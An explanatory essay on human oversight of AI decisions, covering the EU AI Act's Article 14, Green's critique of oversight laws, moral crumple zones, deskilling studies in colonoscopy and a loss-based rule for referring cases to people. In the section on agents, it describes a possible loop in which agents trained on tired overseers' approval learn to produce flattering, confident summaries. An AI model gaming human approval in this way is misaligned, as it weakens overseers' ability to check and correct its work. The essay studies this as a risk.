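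*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested clearly beat the market price they were given. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't either, so this weakness isn't specific to AI. A market price summarises what many people already think, but there is no market on whether the official should close her schools, so an AI that did well by following prices would have no price to follow in her case.

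Whether an answer can be checked later also matters. One of the Cup's questions was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship *MV Hondius*. Hantavirus outbreaks are unusual, but anyone could answer this question at the deadline by counting cases. The official needs to know how many patients the hospitals would have if she closed the schools and how many if she left them open, but she will see only the number for the option she chooses.

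Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as an unsolved problem for AI forecasters. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens. Even an accurate answer can mislead. Suppose officials usually close schools only when an outbreak is already severe. A forecaster could correctly say that hospitals are more likely to fill up in regions that close their schools, even though closing schools reduces the number of patients. An official who took this forecast as advice would keep her schools open for the wrong reason.

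The institute's researchers are studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This gives them the missing comparison, but only in a world whose rules are fixed and known to the game's designers.

Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the present case, but past rates may be a poor guide for longer forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that both people and AI systems using this approach have underestimated AI progress every year, perhaps because the field was changing so quickly. Forecasts about a new virus could go wrong in the same way. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge in forecasts over several years, but AI systems haven't been good for long enough to test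 this rigorously.

The tournaments weaken the idea that people have a special gift for predicting one-off events, because bots now do about as well on many of them. But they provide no evidence that either a bot or the official would know what closing the schools would achieve. She could reasonably ask a well-tested AI how many patients her hospitals will admit by next Friday and give its answer considerable weight. If she asks whether freeing hospital beds would be worth six weeks of lost schooling, however, a tournament could not score the answer because no later event would settle the question.

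## Oversight rules and the conditions they depend on

Many lawmakers have responded to the risks of AI advice by requiring a person to oversee it, but few have asked for evidence that the overseer can do the job.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

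- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule.

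These duties do not bind anyone yet. The *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias as novel and hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act focuses on suppliers and so does too little about how design and working conditions cause the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. Awareness is also a low standard. The doctors in the ChatGPT trials had learned to question a language model's output, but many still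 followed the errors planted in it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of ways regulators could check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but would have to stage failures to find out whether anyone would press it in time.

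New York State has a similar rule for its own agencies. The LOADinG Act, as signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2024, requires continuous and "meaningful human oversight" of automated decision systems, according to Biometric Update's *New York governor signs legislation addressing AI consumer data protection*. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that agencies may not let software decide who receives unemployment benefits or child-care assistance unless a person consistently monitors it. They must also assess their systems and publish the results.

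### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and other documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that people often cannot do what these rules assume they can. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk sign each one. Legislators still propose such bans. A California bill introduced in February 2026 would stop agencies from using automated output as the "sole basis" for an adverse decision about services, though it would also require them to verify the output (California Legislature, *State agencies*, 2026).

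Officials have more power when they can use discretion than when they only sign off on decisions, but Green cites evidence that they often use that discretion badly. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

Rules on "meaningful" oversight usually call for an overseer who understands the algorithm and weighs its advice against everything else that matters. Green objects that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. He also cites simulated court cases in which judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. People can do this without realising it. An official who sees a forecast of hospital beds every morning may likewise start to care more about beds and less about schooling, although nobody has given her a reason to.

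Green also argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes matters worse, because it reassures people about systems that agencies should not be using. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But that reassurance holds only if the score never changes a sentence, in which case the score is useless.

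Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before anyone used the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after a public report, a public meeting and a vote of the city council.

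The evidence on overrides is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Child-welfare workers resisted many faulty scores, as he acknowledges, and the judge in Dane County required needless cash bail less often than the algorithm would have. But his point about the burden of proof still applies even if oversight sometimes works. An agency that relies on human review to make a system safe should be able to show that the review works.

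For a virus that appeared three weeks ago, no agency could run the experiments Green calls for. In such cases, he says people should decide alone if the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. That keeps a misleading number from the official but doesn't improve her own forecasts. The public review he proposes is more useful here, because people can debate the values at stake without knowing anything about the virus.

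### What the affected person is owed

Some defenders of human decisions could accept all of Green's evidence, because they hold that a person facing a serious decision is owed a human decision-maker whatever the effect on accuracy. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context. Someone who loses a disability benefit can reasonably want a person to consider her circumstances, hear her objections and answer for the result, even if the software is right about most other claimants.

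Insisting on human decisions harms other claimants when officials make more mistakes than a machine would. If officials wrongly refuse 8 in every 100 eligible people and a machine would wrongly refuse 5, insisting on human decisions denies three more eligible people their benefit, and each of them also has a complaint about justice. Green himself cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq for the view that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable.

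A compromise is to automate the decision and give people a right to human review afterwards. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom will not know how to request a review.

Even if the right is valid, it does not justify a token signature, because a clerk who spends ten seconds on a claimant's file has not given her the real consideration she is owed. The right also fits decisions about individuals better than it fits the school closure, which affects every family in the region.

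### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who acts as a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much was left. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she points out that designers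 had left them with misleading information and managers had kept the plant running despite knowing about problems with a clogged filter.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Green describes a similar response in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

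These cases show that blame can fall on the nearest person, but they don't show how often that blame is unfair. An operator who ignores a clear warning deserves some blame. But a legal duty of oversight can make unfair blame more likely, because it makes someone responsible without necessarily giving her the means to prevent the failure. Fear of being blamed may also make her more likely to follow the machine's advice.

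### Time, authority and independent information

A benefits officer who must clear 200 AI recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, she can check at most 42 and has no time for the other 158, so a right to override the AI's recommendations doesn't help her with those.

AI can make this problem worse by giving people more work to review. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an eight-month study of a US technology company, where greater productivity with generative AI came with mental fatigue and weaker decisions.

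An overseer also needs to be able to use her authority without being penalized for it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and pressure from superiors can make it rational for an official to accept an AI's output even if she has a formal right to reject it. For example, an agency that judges its staff by how many cases they complete rewards them for agreeing with the AI.

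The health official also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of readings, but the one they relied on was misleading. Daily hospital admissions would give her an independent check on the forecast, but a second dashboard built on the same influenza data would not.

### Bainbridge's irony and the loss of skill

An overseer who has time, authority and good information must also know how to do the task. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation erodes this skill. When a machine runs an industrial process, the operator's remaining job is to watch it and take over if it fails. That requires skill at diagnosing the fault and working the controls, and people lose such skills when they don't use them. Automation therefore takes away the operator's practice on ordinary cases and leaves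 her with the hardest ones, so she needs more training than before. Airlines deal with this partly by encouraging pilots to fly by hand from time to time.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors at four centres in Poland lost skill after the centres introduced AI for colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel (reviewed in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The AI helps doctors detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after.

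Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, but they found them in 145. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study does not establish that AI caused the fall. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients before and after differed. They adjusted for several differences and still found a decline, but others may remain. They also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much doctors find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from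 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.

A newer trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and 30.0% after they stopped using it. Among the experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

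The Norwegian trial also lacked a comparison group that never used AI. Some of its less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, and it counted larger polyps of any kind instead of adenomas. But its estimate for experienced doctors makes a fall as steep as the one in Poland unlikely. Together, the two studies do not settle whether a few months of using AI weakens this skill.

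The two studies are also a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because a doctor who uses the AI still steers the camera and looks at the screen, so she keeps practising. An official who spends five years approving forecasts without making any would get much less practice, and neither study examined a case like that.

### Agents and the people who approve their work

AI agents are systems that carry out many steps of a task, such as editing files or making payments, with little direction. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. The paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiments, and the evidence is much stronger for some of its claims than for others.

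The paper's best-supported claim is about attention. Agents produce plans and actions faster than people can read them and repeatedly ask for approval, so users stop looking closely at what they approve. Decades of automation experiments make this plausible. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

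Their evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner. It includes users' own reports and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Weaker connectivity while writing an essay doesn't show that they lost the ability to judge essays. Much of the other research they cite also concerns people who use AI for their own work, not people who oversee agents for months.

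The most worrying part of the argument is what Mitchell and colleagues call a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train AI on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which would make the next overseer even less likely to look closely. Evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them supports one link, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no measurement of the whole loop.

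They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and overseers who gain nothing from approving the output. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. If she catches 8 of 20, her employer has a direct measure of over-reliance, though only for errors like the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse the monitoring for surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of its purpose.

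### Four places for human judgment

Most of the rules discussed so far have a person approve or reject each result at the end of the process. She could instead decide only the cases the machine refers to her, set its objectives and risk thresholds beforehand, or audit it and stop it when necessary.

| Where the person decides | What this requires | What can go wrong in a new situation |
|---|---|---|
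| Approving each case | Time, authority, skill and independent information for every case | She may know no more than the machine does |
| Taking the cases the machine passes on | A machine that can tell which cases it handles badly | It may decide a new kind of case with full confidence |
| Setting objectives and thresholds beforehand | Clear values and a list of situations that might arise | The situation may be missing from the list |
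| Auditing or stopping the system | Repeated cases, known outcomes and a safe way to stop | There may be only one case, and stopping may do harm |

Having an overseer approve each case suits decisions that are few and slow, and on which she has information the machine lacks. With 200 cases a day, she has about two minutes for each. If the machine decided 180 and referred the other 20 to her, she would have 21 minutes for each of those. But she would then see only the difficult cases, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about, so she would also need to practise on some ordinary ones.

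People who set objectives beforehand, such as how much schooling to give up for hospital beds, have the most time to think, and they can use robust decision making to find out where a plan would fail. But somebody has to foresee the trade-off. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance every way an agent could fail, because developers build agents to choose their own steps.

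Auditors can find patterns that no single case reveals, such as a higher error rate for one group of claimants. But they need many cases and usually have to wait for outcomes.

Stopping the system is quicker, but Article 14 assumes that the system can be stopped in a safe state. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail with agents that take irreversible actions. Stopping an agent after it has published private medical records does not make them private again. The health official can switch off her forecasting system at any time, but she must still decide whether the schools open on Monday.

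An organisation can combine all four. For recurring decisions, it seems sensible for people to set the thresholds in public, for the machine to refer doubtful cases to a person, and for auditors to examine a random sample of the rest. This depends heavily on the machine referring the right cases.

### When a machine should pass on a case

A machine should pass a case $x$ to a person when

$$L_M(x) > L_H(x) + c,$$

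where $L_M(x)$ is the expected loss if the machine decides, $L_H(x)$ is the expected loss if the person decides, and $c$ is the cost of the review.

Suppose a wrong decision on a benefit claim does $1,000 of harm and a review by an official costs $30. If the machine has a 10% chance of being wrong on a claim and the official has a 4% chance, the expected loss is $100 if the machine decides and $70 if the official does ($40 from possible error plus $30 for the review). The machine should pass the claim to the official. If the machine's chance of being wrong were only 6%, its expected loss would be $60, and it should decide the claim itself.

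The rule depends on the true expected loss, but the machine can only estimate it. Suppose a claimant has a new illness whose symptoms resemble a familiar one. The machine estimates its chance of error at 2%, which gives an expected loss of $20, so it keeps the claim. If the true chance is 50%, the true expected loss is $500, and the official never sees a claim that especially needed to be passed on.

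Developers can add a detector that compares each case with the training data and flags unusual ones. The detector helps when a case is visibly new, such as a form with a diagnosis that is not in the training data, but it misses familiar-looking data with an unfamiliar cause. In the third week of the outbreak, admissions, temperatures and ages might all look like those of a bad flu season, even though the virus spreads between children quite differently than flu does.

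Random audits offer some protection because they select cases regardless of the machine's confidence. If 100 of 10,000 claims involve the new illness and auditors examine a random 2% of all claims, they have about an 87% chance of examining at least one of the 100. They would still have to recognise the mistake. Random audits can't help with the decision to close the schools, because it is a single case.

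People can also set limits on the system's use in advance. The ministry could require a human decision for any disease missing from the training data. This would work for the outbreak, because a laboratory can establish that a virus is new even if the forecasting system cannot. It would not work for a known virus that had begun to spread in a new way, unless the rule also covered that case.

The expected loss if the official decides is also uncertain. Suppose the evidence allows an expected loss of anywhere from 20 to 500 if the machine decides, and from 40 to 450 if she does, plus a review cost of 30. With the review cost included, her range is 70 to 480, so someone who compares the worst cases would pass the decision to her, while someone who compares the best cases would leave it with the machine. If she is as likely as the machine to misjudge the virus, the reason to pass her the decision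 is her authority over values, not her accuracy.
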